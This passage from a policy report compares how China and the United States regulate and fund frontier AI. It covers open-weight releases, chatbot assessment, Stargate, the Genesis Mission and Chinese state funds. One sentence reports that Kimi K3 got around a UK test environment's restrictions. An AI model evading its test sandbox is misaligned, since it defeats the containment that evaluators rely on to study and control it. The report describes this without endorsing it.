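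The CAC and other agencies went further in their May 2026 opinions on agents. They told developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour, and said users should have the final say over an agent's decisions. They also named "operational loss of control" as a risk. That phrase also covers an ordinary agent that deletes the wrong files, so it does not show that the agencies had AGI in mind.

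A general AI law has been close for several years. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both promised a draft, which never reached the legislature, and the 2025 plan dropped that promise. Officials returned to the subject in 2026:

| Date in 2026 | Who | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| March | Legislature's standing committee | Strengthen research on AI legislation |
| 11 May | State Council | Speed up a comprehensive law for AI's "healthy development" |
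| 11 May | Standing committee | Research and draft, then consider a bill if circumstances allow |
| 31 July | NDRC, the economic planner | Speed up the "AI Law" |
| 3 November | NDRC | Speed up a "basic and comprehensive" law, with safety standards and ethics rules for AI's whole life cycle |

The wording of the two May plans comes from Legal Daily, the July statement from IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026), and the November statement from Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The officials have become more definite, but none gave a date, and the standing committee can still postpone the bill.

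Zhi Zhenfeng defends the delay, arguing that narrow rules can deal with problems quickly and that lawmakers should wait to pass a general law until they understand how the technology is developing and how people use it. He wants the filing and assessment system moved from ministry rules into higher law over the next three to five years. Most of his other priorities, such as clearer rights to use training data, would help the industry. Several groups of legal scholars, including ones at Nanjing and Zhejiang universities, have published their own draft laws.

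### Training and open weights

No published Chinese rule appears to limit the compute used to train a model or require a licence to begin training. The 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore train a system much more capable than its public products and use it for its own research without passing the security assessment. Ethics committees might object, but they have no capability threshold to apply.

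Chinese companies are also largely free to publish the weights of their best models. Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. The next day Xi told the Shanghai conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", though in the same speech he warned about the pace of AI. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) suggests that limits may now be necessary.

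Graham Webster concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* (Tech Policy Press) that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in publishing Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 or GLM 5.2. He thinks open release has helped China because it puts Chinese technology into use around the world and may win goodwill. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* found in late 2025 that many kinds of Chinese organisations were releasing open models with government support, so a sudden ban would hurt more than one or two firms.

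TC260 acknowledges in version 3.0 that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer can't repair every copy. Wen's interviewer said the framework draws red lines for how people download and use open models, which would restrict users more than the companies that publish the models. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says Beijing may introduce "tiered governance", presumably with stricter rules for riskier models. China also brought in new AI export controls in the autumn, but a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* says they are "not the end of open weight".

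Some developers have begun to hold back without a published order to do so. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). That was still far above its predecessor's 33%, and Moonshot published the weights anyway in November.

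Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, wrote on 13 September that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure. He called for China to strengthen AI security comprehensively. His argument supports better Chinese defences more clearly than it supports tighter limits on AI. It might also support more open models, since Chinese developers promote these as tools that defenders can inspect and adapt.

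It could also support restrictions later. If a closed American model is dangerous because it can find flaws in Chinese networks, an open Chinese model with the same skill is dangerous too, and anyone can download it. Chinese models can also evade controls. In August, Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times.

### Is China the stricter regulator?

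China is arguably stricter because it can keep a product off the market. A Chinese company must submit any public chatbot for assessment, however capable it is, while the American order of June 2026 is voluntary. The CAC also has provincial offices, a registry and years of practice in testing models. It could probably add questions about pathogens or hacking to the assessment without waiting for an AI law. In the United States, Congress would have to create a comparable power.

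However, the process starts when a company offers a service to the public, regardless of what the model can do. Most of the dangers specific to AGI could arise earlier, while a laboratory trains a model or uses it internally, or later, when outsiders modify its published weights. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Chinese frontier companies have worse safety and transparency practices than even xAI. It proposes that Beijing pass binding rules at least as strong as California's law on frontier models.

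The view that China leaves frontier development largely free is more convincing for AGI. China controls what chatbots tell the public much more tightly than the United States does, but a chatbot that gives acceptable answers can pass the CAC's tests however powerful its model is. There is no public record of the CAC blocking access to a Chinese model because it was too capable, whereas the US Commerce Department blocked access to Fable and Mythos for that reason.

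Chinese officials may have privately made requests like those Washington made to Anthropic. Outsiders learned of Washington's requests because company staff and officials talked to reporters, and Anthropic later published its objections. A Chinese laboratory would have little reason to publicise such a request, so a staged release like that of GLM-5.3 could be the company's own decision or a response to a private request from the CAC.

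## How the United States invests in advanced AI

The federal government has restricted some frontier models but funds very little of their development. In 2026 the White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, which is what four technology companies together spend on buildings and equipment in about 14 hours.

### What the companies spend

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital investments in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Three of the four have raised their planned spending since January, and the January figure for Microsoft is an outside estimate.

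| Company | 2026 plan, as of January | 2026 plan, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

Most of this spending is for AI, but the companies don't state an exact share. Alphabet said the "vast majority" of its third-quarter spending went on technical infrastructure to support AI. Amazon's cloud division, which also hosts ordinary websites and databases, accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in spending that quarter. Companies also use their AI chips much of the time to answer customers' questions rather than train new models, so the share that pays for frontier development is smaller still.

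The companies justify the spending by citing customer demand. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, says demand still exceeds supply, and Amazon expects its cloud revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald found no mention of superintelligence in either Amazon's or Alphabet's latest results. Executives may leave it out because they think shareholders prefer to hear about revenue. But the spending can make commercial sense even to a board that has no opinion about AGI.

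Shareholders can also lose patience. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in one day in October after disappointing results, and that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. The companies still plan to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks their total could reach $1 trillion.

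### Land, power and tax rules

The government's most visible contribution is land. The Energy Department identified 16 federal sites for data centres in April 2025, and in July it invited private developers to four of them: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. Progress has been slow. In July 2026, the department's nuclear weapons agency chose the company Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River for a one-gigawatt (GW) data centre, which would use roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. According to the agency's announcement, NNSA (2026), this is not a final award.

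A much bigger project is under way at another federal site, a former uranium plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. The Department of Energy (2026) is leasing land there for a 10 GW campus to an affiliate of SB Energy, which belongs to the Japanese investor SoftBank. SB Energy has promised to pay for $4.2 billion of transmission lines and for a faster clean-up of the site. Under its trade and investment deal with the United States, Japan is providing $33.3 billion for gas-fired power, nearly 28 times what the White House requested for the AI and quantum office. American negotiators obtained this money without an appropriation from Congress.

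OpenAI will be the tenant. The chipmaker Nvidia, which will be the site's only supplier of AI chips, has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease and power payments, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026). If OpenAI can't pay, the loss falls first on Nvidia rather than on taxpayers. The first 800 megawatts (MW) of computing capacity are due in 2028, and construction should run through 2032, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026).

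Tax rules probably help the companies more than any of these sites do. The budget law of July 2025 lets a business deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year instead of spreading it over several. A profitable company that buys $100 million of servers can cut that year's federal tax by $21 million, compared with about $4 million under the ordinary schedule. It pays more tax in later years, so the benefit resembles an interest-free loan. The same rule covers tractors and bakery ovens, so it is poor evidence of the government's intentions for AI.

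Direct loans and civilian purchases are much smaller. The Energy Department agreed in November 2025 to lend $1 billion towards restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has contracted to buy the reactor's electricity. OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 in 2025, so civilian agencies provided little revenue to either company, though military contracts are larger.

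### Stargate

Trump announced Stargate at the White House on his second day in office, in January 2025, beside the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. The companies planned to spend $500 billion on American data centres for OpenAI, with a total capacity of 10 GW, according to RCR Wireless' *Oracle, OpenAI add 4.5 GW of Stargate AI capacity*. The funding is private, though Trump endorsed the project and promised to clear obstacles to it.

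The companies have built part of it. In *OpenAI Stargate*, Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements, counted seven American sites in April 2026, of which only the one in Abilene, Texas, was running, at about 300 MW. By November, Epoch AI estimated in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* that the site had 824 MW of power for computing equipment, chips equivalent to about a million of Nvidia's H100s and a capital cost of $31.2 billion. That is about 6% of the promised money and about 8% of the promised capacity, or somewhat more if the promised capacity included power for cooling.

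Stargate's next sites are well behind Abilene. In July neither of the other two Texas sites had any computing power online, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* and *OpenAI Stargate Milam*. Epoch AI expects Shackelford to cost $53 billion and Milam $32.5 billion. The New Mexico site was still under construction in September, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that it will have about five times Abilene's present computing capacity by the end of 2028. In April Epoch AI expected the seven sites together to exceed 9 GW by 2029, so most of that capacity would have to be added in the next three years.

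Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026) reports that the Abilene campus went offline for days at a time in its first winter, and that two buildings due in March 2026 were still not running in June. In March, Oracle and OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the campus from about 1.2 GW to 2 GW because of difficult financing terms and OpenAI's changing forecasts, according to a Bloomberg story summarised by Tom's Hardware. Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect" and said the wider build-out was on track, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports*. Both accounts could be right, since a company can abandon one expansion and build elsewhere. Cleanview says Microsoft later took the capacity OpenAI gave up.

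If Stargate were a state programme, officials would presumably have had some say in whether OpenAI or Microsoft got that capacity. The White House doesn't control the permits either. Texas recently paused approval of data-centre gas plants for two months, then in November approved one of nearly 2.6 GW for the Shackelford site. According to *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026), the state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had campaigned on pausing all data-centre permits until new safeguards were ready.

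### How the Genesis Mission works

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025, is the main civilian programme that the government itself runs. Its goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade. The Energy Department leads it because its national laboratories have many of the country's fastest supercomputers, large stores of scientific data and some automated laboratories.

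The department is to connect these into an "American Science and Security Platform". The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* describes the platform as a closed loop. For example, an AI model trained on earlier results might propose a new battery material. Robots would make and test it, and the model would use the measurements to propose a better one.

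The order gave the department five main tasks:

1. within 60 days, list at least 20 national challenges in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear science and semiconductors
2. within 90 days, identify the computing resources available to the platform
3. within 120 days, choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add others securely
4. within 240 days, review the laboratories' capacity for automated experiments
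5. within 270 days, try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge, using existing resources

These are mostly planning tasks. *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025) points out that executive orders bring no new money, and that this one directed only the Energy Department to take specific actions. Other agencies had to be persuaded to take part.

The persuasion has worked fairly well. By November 2026 about 70 organisations had joined the Genesis Mission's consortium, up from 40 in July, and companies had pledged $2.5 billion of computing time, access to models and similar help. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) reports 20 participating federal agencies, 33 challenges and 297 research projects at 369 institutions. A $293 million call for proposals drew more than 5,000 submissions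 in six weeks. The department has also unveiled its platform and brought a new supercomputer, Lux, into service at Oak Ridge in under a year.

These are all preparations for research, and one year is too short to tell whether scientists are making discoveries faster. Darío Gil, the mission's director, said that making old datasets usable by AI still needs "a huge amount of effort" (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

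The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (October 2026) describes its latest awards as advancing "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". One project in the wider portfolio uses AI to simulate up to a billion scenarios for the electricity grid in 24 hours. Another uses AI to help design, license and run nuclear plants. Neither project requires AGI, though both could be very useful.

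### What Congress has paid for

The mission's large headline figures are mostly pledges and requests.

| Money | Amount | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department work on AI models, through September 2026 | $150 million | Appropriated in the July 2025 budget law |
| White House request for the department's AI and quantum office, fiscal 2027 | $1.2 billion | Rejected by both chambers |
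| Senate committee's draft for Genesis work in three Energy Department offices, fiscal 2027 | Up to about $468 million | Not passed |
| Participating agencies' commitments | Over $5 billion | Pledged by the agencies |
| Companies' contributions | $2.5 billion | Pledged, largely as computing and model access |

The first item has the most ambitious wording. The 2025 law directs the department to support "self-improving" AI models, a phrase that in other settings refers to systems that build their own successors. But Sokhansanj and Arnold list engineering uses from the law, such as more efficient chips and new energy technologies. The Genesis order describes similar work but doesn't cite the law.

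Fiscal 2027 began in October 2026 without a new budget for the Department of Energy, and a stopgap law keeps it at 2026 funding levels until 11 December. The Senate committee's draft would give Genesis less than half of what the White House wanted for the AI and quantum office, though the two figures don't cover exactly the same offices. Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding" and could not reach its intended scale unless Congress adopted it as its own.

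The agencies' $5 billion probably includes a lot of money that Congress had already approved for other research, since agencies can't appropriate funds for themselves. Some scientists evidently fear that Genesis is growing at the expense of ordinary science. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis.

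### The Manhattan Project comparison

The order compares Genesis to the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or very roughly $35 billion in today's money. At its peak, the Manhattan Project used about 0.4% of US economic output in a year. The same share today would be over $100 billion, around a hundred times the request that Congress rejected. Even if every pledge from agencies and companies is new money, Genesis is far smaller.

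The aims differ too. The wartime project had one product and a clear test of success, whereas Genesis has 33 challenges and a productivity goal that is hard to measure. The White House's launch announcement instead named the Apollo programme as the inspiration. Apollo isn't a much better match, because it also had a single goal, and everyone could see when the country reached it. Genesis is also not the programme to acquire AGI that the congressional commission had proposed a year earlier.

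Officials have also compared private data centres to the Manhattan Project. When the Energy Department chose its four sites in July 2025, its secretary said that building AI on federal land would "accelerate the next Manhattan Project", according to Site Selection (2025). The comparison is more defensible here on size alone. The four big companies' capital spending in 2026 equals more than 2% of American output, several times the wartime project's peak share, although some of that money is spent abroad. But the US government owned the wartime plants and decided what they made, whereas at Portsmouth it is a landlord and OpenAI will choose which models to train.

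### Talk of a government stake

In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel, a chipmaker that matters for AI, paying mainly with grants it had already promised. In June 2026 it was reportedly also discussing a stake in OpenAI, though Chen (2026) writes in *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* that the two sides had not settled the details.

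OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then suggested a broader version in which each leading AI company would give 5% of its shares to American sovereign funds. Moon (2026) attributes this to the Financial Times in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). No deal with either company appears to have followed.

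Five per cent of a $1 trillion company would be worth $50 billion, far more than Congress is likely to spend on civilian AI in the near future. But accepting donated shares would not show that the government was willing to pay for AGI, because they would cost it nothing. The shares would give the government a financial interest in companies whose models it tests and sometimes restricts. This is also a reason to doubt Altman's motives, since a company part-owned by the state might expect gentler treatment.

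### What private money shows about the state

The Ohio lease is weaker evidence of a national AGI plan than its size suggests, because a government with no view on AGI would also welcome a company that cleans up an old uranium plant, pays for new power lines and hires thousands of people. The Japanese money is better evidence of the administration's priorities. American negotiators could have asked for it to go to shipyards or drug factories, but they used some of their bargaining power to get electricity for data centres. The administration clearly wants more AI capacity, though not necessarily for AGI.

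Companies are already spending over $700 billion a year and don't need public money, so the small federal budget doesn't show that Washington is indifferent to AGI.

Frontier AI companies may one day need a federal bailout if investors refuse to fund another year of negative cash flow. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, ruled one out in November 2025, arguing that if one frontier company failed, others would take its place. That is a sensible position for an official who wants a strong industry and doesn't mind which firm leads it. If the Treasury took over payments on a half-built training cluster that no private lender would finance, that would be much clearer evidence that the government wanted the AI the cluster was meant to train.

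## How the Chinese state invests in advanced AI

Public money reaches Chinese AI companies through investment funds, state banks, city subsidies, telecoms carriers and public laboratories. The announced totals are large, but most cover many years and many industries, and some include the same money twice.

### Guidance funds

A guidance fund is an investment fund that a ministry, province or city sets up to steer capital into industries it favours. The government puts in part of the money, state-owned companies and private investors add the rest, and a manager buys shares in companies. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* estimates that government venture funds put $912 billion into strategic industries, of which AI is only one, over a decade. The money came from taxes, land sales and state-owned partners.

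State investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed to China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021 (Chen, 2026, *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*). Their share rose partly because private investors left. Rhodium Group's *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away* describes a collapse in private venture investing after 2021. According to PitchBook (2026), venture deals in Chinese AI fell from $23.3 billion in 2021 to $10.5 billion in 2025, but deals in 2026 had already reached $9.1 billion by mid-April.

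The largest new fund belongs to the NDRC, the economic planner. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* calls it an "aircraft carrier" among guidance funds. When the NDRC announced the fund in March 2025, it expected to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan over 20 years, much of it from local governments and private investors. That averages about 50 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) a year, and the fund also covers fields such as quantum technology. Chinese companies expect to spend almost 19 times that yearly average on AI infrastructure in 2026. Venture funds usually buy in their first years and sell later, so the fund's actual spending could be nearer 100 billion yuan a year for a decade and then stop.

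City funds are much smaller. 姚 (2026), in *一周产业基金｜银行系AIC加码早期投资；沈阳发布10亿元AI基金*, describes a 1 billion yuan AI fund in the north-eastern city of Shenyang, which is to invest in robotics and in AI for manufacturing. A Shenzhen fund that has a state bank's investment arm as a partner started with 600 million yuan and has a target of 2 billion over ten years.

### The national AI fund and the chip fund

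In January 2025 the industry and finance ministries set up a national fund that may invest only in AI. It has 60.06 billion yuan and a 13-year life, an average of 4.6 billion yuan ($690 million) a year. According to Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), a reposted trade analysis, 60 billion yuan of the fund's total came from the third phase of the national semiconductor fund.

That phase of the chip fund began in 2024 with 344 billion yuan from the finance ministry, state banks and other state investors, to last 15 years, an average of about 23 billion yuan a year. Adding the two funds together would count the AI fund's 60 billion yuan twice. Beijing may also give chip companies up to 500 billion yuan in extra subsidies, according to a Bloomberg report that Arcesati cites. That would be more than eight times the size of the AI fund, but the spending is not confirmed.

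The AI fund has been slow to spend, or at least to disclose what it spends. An official from the industry ministry said on 19 October 2026 that it had backed a number of high-quality projects, but did not name them. Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) lists three disclosed direct investments, all in developers of large models:

- about 980 million yuan in DeepSeek
- an undisclosed amount in Moonshot
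- 1.4 billion yuan in Kling, the video-generation business of the company Kuaishou

Sina counts about 16 investments when it includes company registrations, and estimates disclosed spending at about 5.4 billion yuan, or 9% of the fund. The longer list includes robot makers and a cybersecurity firm.

The China Internet Investment Fund, which the CAC and the finance ministry founded in 2017, planned to raise 100 billion yuan but has received only 30.1 billion. It owns shares in at least six developers of large models. The CAC also decides whether chatbots may be released to the public, so it sponsors a fund that stands to profit when it approves those developers' chatbots.

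### Bank loans

State banks handle much larger sums. Small and medium-sized technology companies owed Chinese banks 3.27 trillion yuan at the end of 2024, 21% more than a year earlier, according to China Banking News. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan of finance for the AI industry over five years. That averages 200 billion yuan a year, four times the yearly average for the NDRC's fund, which has the same announced total. But borrowers have to repay loans, and the bank's promise covers the whole industry, from chips to applications.

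Neither figure shows how much the banks have lent to developers of frontier models. Their share is probably small, because young laboratories have few assets that a bank could seize if they failed, whereas data-centre operators have land, buildings and servers.

### Compute vouchers and the computing network

Local governments also subsidise AI companies directly. Anhui province offered several million dollars to winners of its general AI competition if they set up there, according to Johnson. Many cities issue compute vouchers, which cover part of a company's bill for renting processors. *Competition in the computing power investment sector intensifies* (2026) reports that a company can receive up to 10 million yuan a year in southern coastal cities but only 1 million in north-eastern provincial capitals. There is no national total for what cities have paid out. The southern maximum, about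 $1.5 million, would help a start-up adapt an existing model but pay for very little of a frontier training run.

The central government coordinates data centre construction across the country through the National Unified Computing Power Network. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang toured sites in Beijing, Hebei and Inner Mongolia in May 2026 to check on progress, according to Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026). An existing policy, "East Data, West Computing", places data centres in inland provinces, where land and electricity are cheap, to serve customers on the coast. *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"* (Kong and Li, 2026) explains that a related system, China Computing Net, pools capacity across provinces so that busy regions can use idle machines elsewhere.

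Officials projected in January 2025 that data infrastructure would draw about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years. Trivium China (2026) puts this at about $60 billion a year and calls it "peanuts" compared with the $760 billion that large American cloud companies plan to spend in 2026. Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026) reports a newer NDRC projection of about 4 trillion yuan for 2026 to 2030, or 800 billion yuan a year.

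These figures are projections, not budgets. The first includes spending by companies, and the second probably does too. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that state-owned telecoms carriers own about a third of China's data-centre capacity, so the same building may appear in both a state projection and a carrier's accounts. The state's largest contribution may be electricity. State-owned grid companies plan to invest about 5 trillion yuan between 2026 and 2030, 40% more than in the previous five years, but they would have to make much of this investment anyway to supply factories, homes and electric cars.

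### What 2,185 EFLOPS means

China had 2,185 EFLOPS (quintillion calculations a second) of "intelligent computing" capacity at the end of June 2026, according to a vice-minister quoted by Xinhua. Xinhua does not give the precision of those calculations, and AI chips do more calculations a second when each uses fewer digits.

Nvidia's H100 chip, for example, can do about a quadrillion 16-bit calculations a second and twice as many 8-bit ones. The Chinese total would equal about 2.2 million H100s if officials counted 16-bit calculations, or 1.1 million if they counted 8-bit ones. Western analysts usually measure capacity in H100 equivalents or electrical power. Epoch AI estimates that the Stargate campus in Abilene alone has about a million H100 equivalents.

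The Chinese figure also appears to measure computing capacity rather than actual use. Slow chips spread over a hundred cities can have the same total EFLOPS as one modern cluster, but they would be much less useful for training a frontier model because the processors in a training run must exchange data constantly.

Measuring capacity in electrical power avoids the problem of precision but not the others. Everlyn and colleagues note that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. They estimate over 24 GW from records of individual buildings, against 56 GW in the United States by the end of 2026. The International Energy Agency's figures for the end of 2025, as summarised by Caixin Global (2026), are 28 GW for China and 52 GW for the United States. All of these figures include data centres that host websites and bank records.

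### BIGAI and the other state laboratories

The state also pays for research directly. A July 2025 press report, reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2025), describes a government-financed network of laboratories where much of China's most advanced AI research is done, often with large technology companies. The report does not include the laboratories' budgets. In 2024 the Chinese Academy of Sciences added a centre for AGI software.

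The clearest example of public funding explicitly for AGI is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). According to Johnson, the city of Beijing founded it in 2020 with backing from the science and education ministries, and its partners are Peking and Tsinghua universities. Its founder and director, Song-Chun Zhu, is a computer-vision researcher who returned from the University of California, Los Angeles.

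Zhu thinks large language models are the wrong route to general intelligence. He compares them to parrots, which repeat what they have heard often enough, and wants machines more like crows, which can solve a new problem after seeing very little. BIGAI calls this approach "small data, big tasks". Its researchers give an agent a simulated body, a set of abilities and values of its own, then let it learn in a virtual home. In January 2024 they presented Tong Tong, a virtual girl who could straighten a crooked picture and wipe up spilled milk without instructions. They compared her to a child of three or four. They have proposed a "Tong test", which would judge AGI by how agents behave in simulated physical and social situations, not by how well they answer questions.

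These results are interesting, but BIGAI chose the tasks and built the world in which Tong Tong performed them. China's leading frontier models come from companies, not from BIGAI. Johnson calls BIGAI a flagship of the state's pursuit of AGI, but gives neither its budget nor any results. Its existence shows that Beijing officials will pay for work on AGI, and that some of that money goes to a researcher who doubts the approach that American AGI forecasts mostly rely on. This fits the Five-Year Plan's language about exploring paths.

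### DeepSeek, Moonshot and the state

DeepSeek was funded by the profits of its founder's investment firm and took no outside capital until June 2026, when it raised $7.4 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *China’s AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days*. The national AI fund invested 980 million yuan, about 2% of the round, for 0.28% of the company. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, led the round and kept control. He also repeatedly told investors that he was still pursuing AGI, according to Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*.

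DeepSeek was soon raising money again. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) describes an October round of at least $12 billion, with backing from the internet company Tencent. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, which appears to cover the same round, puts it at nearly $16 billion and says that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part.

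Moonshot has a similar mix of owners. The state-owned carrier China Mobile and funds linked to the Beijing and Shanghai governments have bought shares, according to a China Daily article on the website BCCCI. China Mobile's 26 billion yuan investment fund often follows a purchase with contracts and joint research, according to Sina. The carrier also has its own data centres, which makes it a useful partner for a company short of compute.

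The Wire China published an argument that Beijing bought into DeepSeek more to tie its products to the rest of the Chinese supply chain than to create a national champion. The national fund's 0.28% stake gives it little voting power. But officials have other ways to influence a laboratory, such as deciding whether to approve its chatbots, and a small stake may mainly give them more information about its plans.

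Officials can also block foreign purchases of AI companies with Chinese roots. Manus, a maker of AI agents, had moved from China to Singapore before Meta bought it. Chinese regulators demanded that Meta undo the purchase, and by August 2026 Manus was preparing to operate independently again, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Resolve in the AI Race* (2026).

Employees also face travel restrictions. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Soon after, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Officials apparently feared that staff might reveal secrets or that the US might detain them. These restrictions deprive the laboratories of foreign customers and contact with other researchers, so they are better evidence that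 Beijing values frontier AI than a 0.28% stake is. They don't show that Beijing expects AGI, since governments also protect secrets about other technologies, such as jet engines.

### Spending in the two countries

Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts that China's main cloud, telecoms and data-centre companies will spend 932 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in 2026, twice as much as in 2025, and estimates American data-centre investment at about $800 billion. Caixin's *AI融资热潮的兴起、裂痕与前景* (2026) puts spending by the large American cloud companies alone at $870.5 billion, and the biggest four plan to spend $720–740 billion. These estimates differ in what they include, but on any of them Chinese companies spend about a sixth to a fifth as much as American ones.

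| What is counted | Period | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' AI infrastructure (China) and data-centre investment (US), from Rhodium Group | 2026, forecast | 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), including state-owned carriers | About $800 billion |
| Venture deals in AI companies, from PitchBook | 2025 | $10.5 billion, including state investors | Much larger; no directly matching figure |
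| Public money specifically for AI, military excluded | 2025 to autumn 2026 | About 5.4 billion yuan ($0.8 billion) disclosed by the national AI fund; local subsidies not included | $150 million appropriated for AI models at the Energy Department; other agencies not included |
| Government venture funds for all strategic industries, from Stanford SCCEI | About a decade | $912 billion | No comparable federal programme |

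The research firm BMI estimates that private investment in AI is about 23 times larger in the United States than in mainland China, according to ChinaTechNews. Public investment is probably larger in China. Recorded Future, a security company, judged in early 2025 that government-led funding there likely exceeded that of the US federal and state governments combined. The figures in the table also suggest this, though they leave out most of what either country's government spends.

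Spending figures overstate how far China trails the US in data centres, because land and construction are cheaper in China and a yuan buys more data centre than the exchange rate suggests. Operators also routinely finish a 100 MW facility in under a year. But money is becoming a serious limit. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had 170 billion yuan left after capital spending in 2025, and were then 16 billion yuan short in the first half of 2026. All of China's AI models bring in about $10.7 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic report between them, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium study, expects that in the long run a lack of finance will constrain Chinese AI more than a lack of chips.

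### Idle data centres

Some of the computing capacity that local governments paid for is of little use. On 25 November 2026 the Study Times, a newspaper of the Communist Party's main training school, criticised local officials who had acquired land and bought chips without finding out what customers needed. According to Radar Digital, the newspaper said that some computing centres had mid-range or weaker chips that could not meet the demands of large language models. Xi Jinping had warned against disorderly expansion in technology industries a month earlier.

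The Study Times put the share of data-centre racks in use at 71.4% at the end of June. A rack counts as occupied even if its processors are idle, so actual use could be much lower. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust* reports that some inland centres gave local companies free vouchers and still could not fill their machines. It also reports that the monthly rent for a server with eight H100s fell from 180,000 yuan to 75,000 as demand moved from training models to running them, which customers prefer to do on nearby servers.

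The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* blames speculative building and competition between local governments. The vouchers add to the problem, because a city that pays more can attract companies from a neighbour without creating new demand. Xinhua also warned about this competition over subsidies in May 2026.

China could be short of compute for AI despite the high vacancy in its data centres. Everlyn and colleagues explain that the industry grew up renting small spaces to many customers, and that many of its buildings don't suit large AI clusters. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rents about a fifth of national capacity. A computing centre in one province could therefore be half empty while a laboratory in Beijing can't get enough processors.

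### Frontier models, chips and robots

No official figure shows how much Chinese spending goes to frontier models, but the funds' portfolios give some idea. The China Internet Investment Fund's 36 known AI investments include 13 in chips and related computing, nine in robotics and other embodied AI, and six in large models. The rest are in applications, data and quantum technology. These are counts of companies, but chips probably receive the most money too, given that the chip fund is larger than the AI fund.

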